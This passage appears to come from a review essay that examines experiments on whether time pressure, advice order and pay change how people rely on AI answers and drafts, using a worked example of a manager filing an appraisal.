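People could not always check as much as they wanted. One student said they normally give AI small tasks so that each result is easy to review and fit into the program. At the hackathon, the student "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code", and later worried about being unable to explain every part of it. A software engineer working in data science, an unfamiliar field, often could not tell whether the AI was doing the right thing. More time would not necessarily have helped, because the engineer lacked the mathematics.

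These accounts fit the cost model. A large block of code takes longer to check than a small one, and someone who doesn't know the subject is less likely to find an error. Zhou and colleagues say participants gave up small, reviewable steps under time pressure, but the interviews they quote contain only one clear case. The four interviewees volunteered for the study and described their own behaviour from memory, so they may remember checking more carefully than they did.

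### Verification debt

If one person skips a check, someone may still have to do it later. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write the same one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Lijo says that the second analyst has borrowed 28 minutes, and that whoever finds the wrong figures will have to repay them.

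*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) applies a similar idea to scientific research. Verification debt is the checking that someone must still do before others can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked AI suggestion creates this debt when somebody bases a later claim or decision on it, but not while everyone treats it as provisional.

The sentence about the finance team is only a suggestion while the assistant's draft is open on Paul's screen. Once he files the appraisal and his director uses it to set Ruth's bonus, that decision depends on a claim nobody has checked. The claim may still be true, since verification debt means only that nobody has verified it.

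Putting off a check can make it harder to do and make an error more harmful. Today Paul could ask the person in finance who worked with Ruth. In two years that person may have left, and the same sentence might have influenced a promotion as well as a bonus. It may also be harder to notice that the claim needs checking, because after so long in Ruth's file it will look like an established fact.

Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that nobody can verify everything. They propose decision gates, which are points where a named person must either check the claims the next step depends on or openly accept the risk of not checking them. For Ruth, a sensible gate would be just before the director sets her bonus. The director could ask Paul how he knows that the finance team was satisfied, and he would have to find out or admit that he doesn't know. Their commentary presents no new data, so it is still unclear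 whether people would check at such a gate or sign off without checking.

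## Do people follow AI more when time is short?

Paul would probably blame the appraisal he filed on having only ten minutes. With a free afternoon, he might not have asked for a draft, or he might have questioned it more. He might also have trusted it just as much but added more of his own, so that less of the result came from the AI. The experiments give a different answer for each of these effects. There is little evidence that hurried people ask for AI more. Whether they follow it more varies from one experiment to the next. Their results do depend on it more in one sense, because they do worse without it.

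### Wanting a draft because the email is urgent

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being project managers at a technology company. The participants saw descriptions of two emails at a time and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or unfamiliar. Each person made 15 choices, 750 in all, and then ranked the four features by how much they had mattered.

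People ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort second, with 2.18, but their choices were much more closely related to effort. They tended to want drafts for emails that were hard to answer (a correlation of 0.597), while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66% of their comments afterwards.

Lai and colleagues overstate this by calling it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 are nearly a tie, so people knew that effort mattered and were mistaken mainly about urgency. The correlations also rest on only 16 emails, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of urgency. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. The preference for AI was about twice as strong for urgent routine emails as for urgent unfamiliar ones, although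 the study was too small to confirm that pattern.

The researchers offer two explanations for the mismatch. Urgent emails are stressful, so people remember them easily. A deadline is also a more respectable reason for using AI than wanting to avoid hard thinking. Both explanations could apply to Paul. A year of someone's work is hard to sum up, so he might have asked for a draft even on a free afternoon.

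However, nobody in this study was in a hurry. Participants read that a reply was due by the end of the day, then took as long as they liked to choose. The results are therefore about which emails people want help with, and someone with only two minutes left might choose differently.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a real time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more, and it may have made them consult it slightly less. People with 30 seconds for each puzzle consulted it on 49.9% of the puzzles where it was available, compared with 53.9% for people with no limit. Asking took up some of the 30 seconds, since participants had to type a question, read the reply and then type their own answer. An assistant that puts a draft on the screen without being asked would avoid this delay.

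### Expecting AI to save time

People in a hurry might also turn to AI because they overestimate how much time it will save. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such expectations with 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, summarising an article or explaining how to boil an egg. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take, and timed 836 people who did them alone or with GPT-4o.

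People expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, and help from a highly intelligent person to save only 17. But people with the AI took about as long overall as people working alone. Predictions were accurate to within three seconds on average for working alone, but nearly a minute too low for working with the AI. The AI did save about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks. On one logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer, mostly because its answers were wordy and hard to follow.

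The AI did make the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale of effort. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake this saved effort for saved time. That is plausible, but the people who made the predictions had not done the tasks immediately beforehand, so they would have had to get that impression from earlier use of AI.

All the tasks took less than five minutes, and nobody worked to a deadline. Paul's assistant read a year of messages for him, which surely saved time. The illusion matters more for a two-line reply. A hurried person may ask for a draft, then spend as long instructing the AI and reading its text as writing the reply would have taken. Yu and colleagues did not test whether people with a larger illusion use AI more, or whether a deadline strengthens the illusion.

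### Experiments that disagree about following

The evidence is harder to interpret once the AI's answer is on the screen. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited how long people could look at two faces. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a countdown. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for looking at a problem and the time for making the final decision. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports on people solving logic puzzles, and Shaw and Nave used the reasoning puzzles from their first experiment.

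| Experiment | What was short | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Time to see the faces before a first answer | More changes to the AI's answer, but no clear rise in accepting its errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Time to examine each tissue image | Estimates closer to the AI's, but no more correct judgements overturned |
| Cao and colleagues | Time for the final decision | Less following |
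| Cao and colleagues | Time to look before a first answer | Depended on the task |
| *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | Time for the puzzle | Marginally more overreliance when the AI's answer came after the person's own |
| Shaw and Nave | Time for the whole puzzle, including the chatbot | Faulty answers followed about as often, correct ones less often |

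Older research is divided too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation under time limits and a later one in which they depended less. They also cite an experiment on predicting students' performance, in which a time limit made it harder for people to move away from the AI's figure, and a study of shoppers' price judgements, in which time pressure did not affect anchoring.

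### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua and colleagues showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 people, displaying each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and gave their own final answer, with no time limit but without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

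Participants changed their verdict on 17.7% of face pairs after viewing them for 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds. The system also improved their accuracy most after the 2-second viewing. The paper describes this as greater reliance, which fits the usual definition because more of the final answers depended on the system.

Hurried people seem to have changed more answers because they disagreed with the system more often, not because they deferred more readily. The published averages imply that about 37% of first answers were wrong after 2 seconds and 32% after 10. People therefore made about 48 changes for every 100 wrong first answers in the fastest condition and 46 in the slowest. The system was nearly always right, so a wrong first answer almost always meant a disagreement with it. This rough calculation suggests that people gave way in about half of their disagreements however much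 time they had. Hua and colleagues also explain the extra changes by the weaker first answers.

Following the system more often would mostly have improved accuracy. Final accuracy was between 78% and 80% in all three conditions, but anyone who had copied all of the system's verdicts would have reached 92.3%.

The system's mistakes are a better test of overreliance, but each person saw only two of them in each condition. Accepting them lowered accuracy in every condition, and Hua and colleagues found no significant difference in how far it fell (p = 0.29). However, they compared falls in percentage points, and people who had seen the faces for 2 seconds had fewer right answers to lose. Relative to its starting level, accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% after 2 seconds, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. This experiment can't settle whether hurried people accept more errors, but a larger one might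 well find that they do.

It was also the researchers' second attempt. Their first experiment used easier faces, and the results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant despite a large sample. They suspect that participants were too accurate on their own for the system to make much difference, and they chose harder faces for the next experiment. That explanation is reasonable, and they reported the first result openly. But anyone who cites the significant experiment should also mention the first, because together they suggest that the effect depends on how hard the task is.

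### Ten seconds to estimate tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

Reliance, measured by the normalised weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). A regression showed a similar increase in the weight on the AI's estimate, from 0.41 to 0.48. Even under the countdown, the experts gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates than to the AI's.

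Part of this rise may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than reliance, because the normalised weight picks up both, and hurried estimates probably vary more from one sitting to the next. If rushed first estimates are less precise, they will also predict later ones less well, and the regression may attribute some of the difference to the AI. A third round under the countdown, without any AI, would have shown how much the experts' estimates varied anyway.

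Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI's mistakes overturned a correct judgement. They treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the level that a common method of DNA sequencing requires. Correct judgements were overturned in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it.

When these errors did happen, the estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe, though not more frequent. But each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it statistically. Severity is worth measuring in a larger study, because an error that moves an estimate from just above the threshold to just below it is very different from one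 that misses by 30 points.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) published an earlier account of this experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, in which reliance rises from 0.49 to 0.55. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on confirmation bias, gives the same two figures for the same number of assessments and appears to use the same data. The three papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

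### Thirty seconds with a chatbot

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants could choose whether to consult the AI, which is closer to how people use it now. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. All of them had the same GPT-4o chatbot as in the first experiment, except on one randomly placed puzzle, which they attempted without it as a baseline.

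| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was faulty | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users' right answers, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' right answers, chatbot faulty | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Gap between the two rows above | 59.6 points | 59.2 points |

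The follow rates cover only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. "Frequent users" are the 315 people who consulted it at least twice.

The follow rates in this experiment do not support the claim that time pressure increases cognitive surrender, although people often describe the experiment as showing this. Participants followed faulty answers about as often with the time limit as without it, and followed correct answers less often with it. The difference between these two patterns was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). One possible reason for it is that the faulty answer is the intuitive one, so a hurried person can accept it at once but may hesitate over the correct one.

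The common description has some basis, however. Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from their three experiments and looked at puzzles where people had consulted a faulty chatbot. Under time pressure, the odds that people followed the chatbot, rather than rejecting it and answering correctly, were 3.19 times as high (p = 0.044, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

That result leaves out people who rejected the chatbot and then got the puzzle wrong. With the time limit, the share who rejected it and answered correctly fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and answered incorrectly rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The share who followed it rose from roughly 76% to 80%. Even without that rise, the odds would have nearly tripled, because so few people found the right answer in time. The pooled result therefore mostly shows that the time limit made it harder to correct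 the chatbot, and is only weak evidence that people were more willing to follow it.

Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy comes from people who might have been right a few seconds later. Running out of time may also have affected the follow rates. The pooled figures imply that people under the limit followed the faulty chatbot 80% of the time, but the rate given for the experiment itself is 72.3%, and Shaw and Nave don't explain the difference. If the lower figure counts people who ran out of time as not following, those who did answer may have followed the chatbot a little more than people without a limit.

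### Depending on AI without trusting it more

One way to measure how much people's results depend on the AI is to compare their accuracy when the chatbot is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. Among frequent users, this gap hardly changed under the time limit. By this measure, hurried users depended on the chatbot a great deal, but no more than those with unlimited time.

The time limit did make a difference when frequent users' accuracy was compared with that of people working without the AI. With a correct chatbot, frequent users scored 33 points above the unaided level when they had no limit and 39 points above it when they had 30 seconds. With a faulty chatbot, they scored 27 points below the unaided level without a limit and 21 points below it with one. The correct chatbot helped more under the time limit, and the faulty one did less harm, because people working alone made more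 mistakes when they had less time. The comparison is approximate because frequent users chose to consult the chatbot, while the unaided figures cover everyone.

The other experiments also suggest that AI can make up for part of the accuracy people lose when they hurry. In the face-matching experiment, people who had 2 seconds were about 5 points less accurate in their first answers than people who had 10 seconds. After they saw the system's answer, the gap was only about 2 points. In the pathology experiment, the countdown added 1.7 points to the average error when experts worked alone and 0.5 points when they had the AI, although that difference was not statistically significant.

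A deadline also changes what counts as overreliance, because people do worse on their own when they have less time. Suppose Paul sorts 100 job applications with an AI and copies all 20 of its mistakes, whether he has a day or an hour. Without the AI, he would have got 15 of those 20 right in a day, but only 8 in an hour. He therefore over-relies 15 times with a day and 8 times with an hour, although his behaviour is the same and the applicants are treated no better. A low count of overreliance under pressure may mean only that the deadline had made people's own judgement worse.

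### What might reconcile the results

The experiments shortened different parts of a decision. Hua and colleagues limited the time before the first answer, so people had only a weak opinion when they saw the AI's advice and could not look at the faces again. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. Their participants tended to stick to their first answers, and perhaps they needed time to be persuaded out of them. If so, people should follow an AI more when they have less time to form an opinion, and less when they have less time to consider its advice. A single limit on the whole task combines the two effects, so it could make people follow the AI more or less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* similarly says that its own result probably depended on how rushed people were at each stage.

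How the advice reaches the person may also matter. The face-recognition verdict and the pathology estimate appeared automatically and took only a moment to read. Shaw and Nave's participants had to ask the chatbot for help and wait for a reply, which could take too long. This may partly explain why they followed its correct answers less often under the time limit.

People are less sure of themselves on a hard task, which also makes them more likely to change their answers. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study switched to the system's answer on about 30% of pairs when they had only guessed, but on fewer than 7% when they had felt certain. At each level of confidence, they switched at almost the same rate whether the system was right or wrong. They seem to have relied on their own confidence to decide when to switch, with little sense of when the system had made a mistake. A time limit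 on an easy task might not lower that confidence enough to change how often people switch, which would fit the researchers' earlier experiment.

No single experiment has tested these explanations against each other. The studies also differed in their tasks, AI systems and measures of reliance, and any of these differences could explain some of the disagreement.

### From a single answer to a draft

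All of these experiments on whether people follow AI use single answers, such as "same person", a percentage or the solution to a puzzle, rather than drafts. Cao and colleagues' participants gave their own response first and kept it if they did nothing, whereas Paul starts from the assistant's text, so "solid" stays if he runs out of time to change it. The same tendency to stay with the existing answer could therefore make people follow an AI less in the laboratory and more at work.

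A hurried person can also choose which parts of a draft to spend time on, a choice a puzzle doesn't offer. Hua and colleagues and Rosbach and colleagues both point out that real deadlines usually cover a batch of work rather than each item in it. Paul can spend nine of his ten minutes on the billing migration and one on everything else. He might then correct the date in the first sentence and never consider the criticism in the last. An average measure of reliance would not show that the deadline had affected one judgement much more than another. Timed essay writing is closer to Paul's situation, although it also matters there whether people have thought about the question before they see the AI's text.

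## Does it matter whether the AI comes before or after one's own thinking?

Paul opened the assistant's draft before he had thought about Ruth's year. He could have spent the first few minutes on his own notes, then asked the assistant for a draft or only for comments on what he had written. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this order together with a time limit. Their participants wrote essays, which makes the experiment the closest yet to real drafting under a deadline. The researchers conclude that starting with AI helps people who are short of time and harms people who are not. Their data more firmly support the narrower claim that extra time did much more for people who had started on their own.

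### An essay in ten minutes or thirty

The 393 participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and released the company from future liability. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents that varied in quality and took different sides. These included a government brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

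About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. The researchers also randomly assigned access to a GPT-4o chatbot that had all seven documents loaded. Some participants could use it only in the first third of their time, some throughout, some only in the last third, and some never.

An LLM scored the essays, adding a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy, and subtracting a point for each invention, repetition or writing error. One researcher checked 100 participants' essays by hand and agreed with the LLM about 95% of the time on whether a given argument was present. Participants later summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points. The one-sidedness score is the gap between the number of arguments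 for and against the offer, so an essay with five on one side and one on the other scores 4.

| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min | One-sidedness, 10 min | One-sidedness, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 3.13 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 3.34 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 | 2.03 | 3.42 |
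| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 | 2.49 | 4.41 |

### How strong is the reversal?

Zhi and colleagues call their result a "temporal reversal". The benefit of extra time for essay scores depended on when people had the chatbot (p < 0.001 for the interaction between access and time). Participants with 30 minutes outscored those with 10 by 3.9 points with late access and 3.0 with no access, but by only 1.2 with access throughout and 0.7 with early access.

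A reversal is a stronger claim than a significant interaction, because it requires the ranking to flip. The interaction could also be significant if early access helped at 10 minutes and made no difference at 30. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. With 10 minutes, people with access early or throughout scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot. So the pairwise tests didn't show that starting with AI was better or worse than working alone at either time limit.

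These tests are strict because they correct for many comparisons at once. The claim gets more support if we pool the two groups that started with the chatbot and compare them with the two that started alone. The groups that started with the chatbot scored about 1.3 points higher with 10 minutes and 1.2 points lower with 30. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, each gap is around three times its standard error, so a real reversal is plausible. But the paper doesn't report this comparison, and it would be convincing only if the researchers had chosen the grouping before they saw the scores.

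The late group's poor performance also explains much of the 10-minute result. These participants had the chatbot only for the last 3 minutes and 20 seconds, when they also had to finish writing, and 38% of them reported using it little or not at all. Their essays contained 2.58 valid arguments on average but scored only 1.86, so they must have lost more points for errors and repetition than they gained for citing and assessing sources. This is a poor test of thinking first. Paul could think about Ruth for two minutes and then use the assistant for the other eight, but nobody in the experiment worked that way.

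### Better thinking or more material?

Even if early access raises scores under a tight time limit, people may not have reasoned any better, because an argument earned the same point whether the writer worked it out or the chatbot listed it. Zhi told Fu, who wrote about the study for the University of Chicago, that the team had wanted to know whether participants adopted the chatbot's arguments or were inspired by them.

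Only 4% to 15% of participants in each group with a chatbot pasted text from it. Many more wrote sentences that shared words with its replies, but some of that overlap may be chance, since the researchers did not compare essays with replies the participants had never seen.

The analysis of arguments is more informative. Among people with access to the chatbot throughout, those given 30 minutes made about 1.2 more valid arguments than those given 10, and nearly all of the extra ones had come from the chatbot. With the longer time, the number of arguments the chatbot had not mentioned rose by only 0.07 in this group, compared with 0.28 with early access, 1.80 with late access and 2.10 with no access.

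That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. For people without a chatbot, every argument counts as their own by definition. People with access throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies in 30 minutes and 3.5 in 10, so with more time, an idea they had reached alone was more likely to match one of the chatbot's and not count as theirs. But the total number of arguments, which isn't affected by this problem, also grew less among people who started with AI.

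The most likely explanation for the 10-minute essay results is that the chatbot supplied content. People with early access understood the documents about as well as people with no chatbot (they judged 51% and 50% of factual statements correctly) and remembered them no better. By their own accounts, 36% used it to summarise the documents and 21% took text or arguments directly from it. Help with getting through seven documents quickly is useful, and participants still had to reach a decision, but nothing in these results suggests that the chatbot made them better at weighing the evidence.

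It is less clear why people who started with AI gained so little from having 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues suspect anchoring. The logs are consistent with this, as people with AI access throughout consulted 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot. The pay arrangement may also explain it. Participants received the same amount however well they wrote, so anyone who soon had an adequate essay had little reason to improve it.

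### Memory and balance

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than people who never had it. The gap was smaller for people with early access, and only marginally significant. With 10 minutes, everyone remembered only about two of the seven documents, so there was little recall for the chatbot to reduce.

With 30 minutes, people who had access throughout were also worse at judging which documents to trust, getting 34% right compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. Yet the groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so if the chatbot did weaken its users' grasp of the sources, they seem not to have noticed.

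Late access had one clear advantage when participants had enough time (30 minutes). Their essays contained about as many arguments as those of people working without a chatbot, but were significantly less one-sided. If every argument counted for one side or the other, the averages imply about 4.3 arguments on the favoured side and 0.9 on the other, compared with 4.8 and 0.4 for people without a chatbot.

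The researchers compared the late group's essays before and after the chatbot became available. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments each in its favour, all of which the chatbot had also given. One of them, who had already decided and written the essay, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept, then added some of the advantages it listed, in nearly the same words. The essay became more balanced, but that doesn't mean the participant reconsidered the decision.

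### Whose ideas people think they are

Order also affects how much of the result people regard as their own. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half only after writing three ideas themselves. Those who started with GPT-4 produced ideas more similar to its suggestions. They rated their ownership of the list at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and gave themselves less credit and the AI more.

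The similarity result is partly built into the design, because people who used the AI later could not have borrowed from it the three ideas they had already written. The paper's abstract also states that early use reduced the number of original ideas, but the averages, 3.9 and 5.6, count all distinct ideas regardless of source, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The ownership ratings do make sense, because people who had written at least three of their ideas unaided were entitled to claim more of the list.

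*PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for online mental health peer support, reports the same feeling in two participants, who saw their own part as proofreading or cleaning up when the AI wrote most of a reply first. Paul's changes to the appraisal were also proofreading.

### Advice before or after a first decision

In testing, the researchers found no case where the chatbot in the essay experiment misrepresented a document, so the experiment provides little evidence about early help that is wrong. Earlier work on puzzles included wrong advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the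 time. Some participants saw its advice along with the puzzle, while others saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change.

The larger of two experiments had 316 participants, who solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. About half saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. In the accuracy figures below, choosing the second-best medicine counts as half correct.

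| AI advice | Countdown | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Followed faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before own answer | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before own answer | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When advice came first, people followed faulty recommendations significantly more often with the countdown than without it (p = 0.008). This is some of the clearest evidence that time pressure can make people accept an AI's mistakes. When advice came second, the increase was smaller and only marginally significant. But under the countdown, people were also 14 seconds faster per puzzle when advice came first, and accuracy was about the same in either order.

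The positive result calls for caution because it rests on one experiment. In the other, 159 people alternated between periods with and without the countdown, and overreliance on advice shown first did not rise significantly (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under the countdown kept up their pace after it disappeared. That is a fair explanation, since it would have reduced the difference between the two kinds of period. Also, half of the faulty advice recommended a medicine that treated the alien but wasn't the best one, so a hurried person who checked that it worked and moved on may have been using the time sensibly.

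The researchers also divided participants into two equal groups by how often they followed faulty advice. Those who followed it less often were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI, with or without the countdown. Those who followed it more often generally did no better than the AI. Some difference between the groups was inevitable, since following faulty advice lowers accuracy. But the pattern largely held when the researchers grouped people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the last ten, so the tendency to follow faulty advice seems to last for at least a session.

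People who tend to overrely on AI may need a different arrangement from those who don't. Some participants got a random mix of puzzles with advice first, advice second or no advice. Among them, under the countdown, those who tended to overrely scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. This comes from an exploratory analysis of fewer than 50 people, so it would need to be tested in another experiment before it could guide software design.

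### When the AI knows more than the user

Starting with AI can also give better answers when its advice is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who read the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

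The AI alone averaged 87%, so any order that led doctors to follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The order that gives the most accurate answers may therefore differ from the one that leaves most of the judgement with the doctor.

Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI before it gave its analysis, and it probably repeated some of what it was given. In a sample of 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined after the trial, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3% where the AI did. Similarly, if Paul tells his assistant that Ruth had an excellent year and then asks for its view, its agreement is weak evidence that he is right. He would learn more by asking for its assessment before giving his own.

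### What an early draft gives and what it replaces

An early draft helps most when someone would otherwise have little to write. In Zhi and colleagues' study, participants working alone produced 3.0 valid arguments in 10 minutes and 5.1 in 30. With only 10 minutes, they had few ideas for a chatbot to displace and much to gain from its summaries. The 10-minute essays did not borrow a larger share of their wording than the 30-minute ones, at least by the researchers' measure. But a person with no time to think has also formed few views to compare with the AI's, so the result reflects the user's own thinking least in the cases where an early draft helps most.

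With ten minutes left, Paul may well have filed a better appraisal by starting from the assistant's draft than by starting from an empty page, even though he hadn't reached its verdict himself. On a free afternoon, he would have had more to lose by opening the draft first, because with that much time to think about Ruth's year, he might have remembered the two colleagues she trained.

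## Do grades, pay or high stakes make people more careful?

Paul was under performance pressure as well as time pressure, which gave him a reason to check, because a mistake could cost him more. When Paul bore only £50 of the loss from a false claim, asking the finance team was not worth his time. If his director would hold the mistake against him and his own loss rose to £500, the same check would be worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £500 = £15 to him and still cost only £5 of his time.

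But being evaluated also gives Paul a reason to adopt whatever text looks safest. If the director mainly notices whether an appraisal sounds professional, Paul will struggle to improve on the assistant's version. "Solid" is also a safe verdict, because he might have to justify "excellent" to his director and "weak" to Ruth. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* cites a survey of managers in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on AI less appropriate, although the managers reported their own behaviour and were not observed.

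Both predictions have experimental support. Much seems to depend on what earns the reward and whether a more careful person could find the mistake.

### Pay and instant feedback together

The best evidence that people can become more careful comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which 450 people solved reasoning puzzles with the same optional, sometimes faulty chatbot as before. A randomly chosen 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

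| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode the chatbot when it was faulty | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers, chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, chatbot available and faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The follow and override rates cover only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. With the bonus and feedback, people overrode faulty answers more than twice as often, but they still followed 57.7% of them. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all the chatbot's answers.

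The faulty chatbot also still lowered people's scores. Without the bonus and feedback, people scored about 12 points lower with it than unaided. With the bonus and feedback, they scored about 19 points lower, because they had become much better at solving the puzzles alone and so had more right answers to lose. The increase from 12 to 19 could be due to chance, since each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot. But there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced this harm.

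It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the money, because people also received feedback. Feedback alone could have taught them within a puzzle or two that the chatbot was sometimes wrong. It could also have taught them that the obvious answer to such puzzles is usually wrong, which would explain some of the 22-point gain on puzzles without the chatbot. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback. Comparing answers to the first puzzle, before anyone had received feedback, would also roughly show the effect of promising money.

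Paul had a lot at stake but got no feedback. Nobody told him he was wrong when he filed the appraisal, and if Ruth objects in a month, he can't use her objection to improve the other appraisals he filed that day. People working to real deadlines rarely find out right away whether each decision was correct. This experiment also had no time limit, so it can't show whether a bonus would still help people who are in a hurry.

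### Taking longer without judging better

Haduong and Smith tested the threat of losing money, without giving participants feedback on each answer. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. They earned $0.50 for each review they judged correctly and, on some reviews, also lost $0.80 if they were wrong.

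The threat made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict, but their final accuracy hardly changed. Most of the extra effort therefore came before they saw the verdict, a stage that people who start from an AI draft usually skip.

People used the advice differently depending on the explanation that came with it. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third read an explanation by ChatGPT. The table shows how the possibility of losing money affected RAIR (switching to correct advice) and RSR (resisting wrong advice).

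| Explanation | Change in RAIR | Change in RSR |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell by 6% |
| Highlighted words | Rose | No change |
| Written by ChatGPT | Fell by 5% | Fell by 8% |

The researchers suspect that the threat made people more sceptical of ChatGPT's explanations, which often sounded generic. That could explain why people rejected more correct advice, but not why they also accepted more wrong advice. The explanations were a poor guide because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whatever verdict the AI had given. With highlighting, the threat raised RAIR, but only back to about where it was without any explanation, since highlighting had lowered it when there was no threat.

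These differences are small, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They had predicted that possible losses would improve people's use of advice, but rejected this prediction. The final version of the paper, from 2025, reaches a different conclusion from an earlier version, so citations should specify the version.

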